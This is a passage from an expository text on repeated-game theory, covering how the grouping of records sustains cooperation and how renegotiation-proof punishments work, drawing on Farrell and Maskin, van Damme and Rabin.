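which looks easier to meet. With p = δ = 0.9 and g = 0.6, it holds for q up to 0.75, compared with 0.44 when there are two groups. But q itself is higher. When Ann uses two groups, the dirty histories include long stretches of mutual defection, which make Ben look unforgiving. An exposed player may not have noticed anything yet and often still cooperates. In some cases cooperation is therefore possible with two groups and impossible with three.

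The best grouping makes each player attend only to their own past defections. If whoever controls the record presents it with this grouping, and δ and λ are both high enough, partners in long games cooperate to the end. No other grouping is better for them.

These equilibria depend on players not testing their beliefs. Under the best grouping, Ben ignores his signals, so he would keep cooperating even if Ann defected once. If enough people tried this, the record would contain many unpunished defections, q would rise, and the threat of punishment would disappear. The standard limits are therefore a better guide for players who experiment and learn from the results than for players who rely on a coarse summary of other people's games, among whom a norm can survive well outside those limits.

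### Agreeing to skip the punishment

Partners who can talk may also agree not to carry out a punishment. Under grim trigger, each earns 0 after a defection, and both would do better to resume cooperating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that such a punishment deters anyone, because a player who expects to talk the other out of it has no reason to fear it.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players like less than another it could have led to. Grim trigger fails this test, as does the one-month punishment after a bad public signal, which lowers both partners' payoffs from 0.917 to 0.826. Permanent defection passes because it includes no better situation for the players to return to.

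In 1983, Joseph Farrell conjectured that only permanent defection would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* disproved this with punishments that benefit the punisher. Suppose Ben cheats and both partners see it. He then works hard for a month while Ann coasts, and then both cooperate again. Ann earns 1.6 that month instead of 1, so she won't agree to skip the punishment.

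Ben gains 0.6 by cheating and loses 1.6 a month later, which deters him if δ is at least 0.375. He also has to accept the punishment. If he refuses, he earns 0 that month and faces the same punishment the next. If he accepts, he loses 0.6 that month but cooperation resumes, so accepting is worthwhile if δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.6, which again requires δ to be at least 0.375. Renegotiation therefore changes the form of the punishment without changing how patient the partners must be. Farrell and Maskin (1989) note that this holds generally in the prisoner's dilemma.

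For other two-player games, Farrell and Maskin's condition requires that, for each player who might cheat, there is a pair of actions that gives the other player at least their agreed payoff and keeps the cheater below their own, even if the cheater deviates again. Patient players can then sustain the agreement. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found an error in one step of the proof, but the condition is still sufficient.

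The condition rules out some collusive outcomes in most games, including competition between two firms that choose quantities. But Evans and Maskin (1989) showed in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every two-player game has at least one efficient equilibrium that satisfies it when the players are patient.

One-sided punishments require the players to know whom to punish. If the business partners see only one result for the firm, each must expect a lower payoff after a bad result than after a good one, or they would shirk. Both would then gain by treating a bad result as a good one, so the threat of punishment would not be credible. With separate ratings, a partner with a bad rating can pay the other 0.75, and the recipient has no reason to waive the payment.

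The prisoners with the dials would also escape their norm if they could talk, because punishment makes all of them hotter. A harmful norm is harder to escape when somebody benefits from enforcing it.

Farrell and Maskin assume that partners can return to full cooperation as soon as they agree to. In Rabin's *Reneging and Renegotiation*, players distrust the promises of someone who has already cheated. This makes an offer to start afresh less convincing, which in some games allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach does. Distrust would not stop the firms in Green and Porter's cartel from calling off a price war, because every firm there knows that nobody has cheated.
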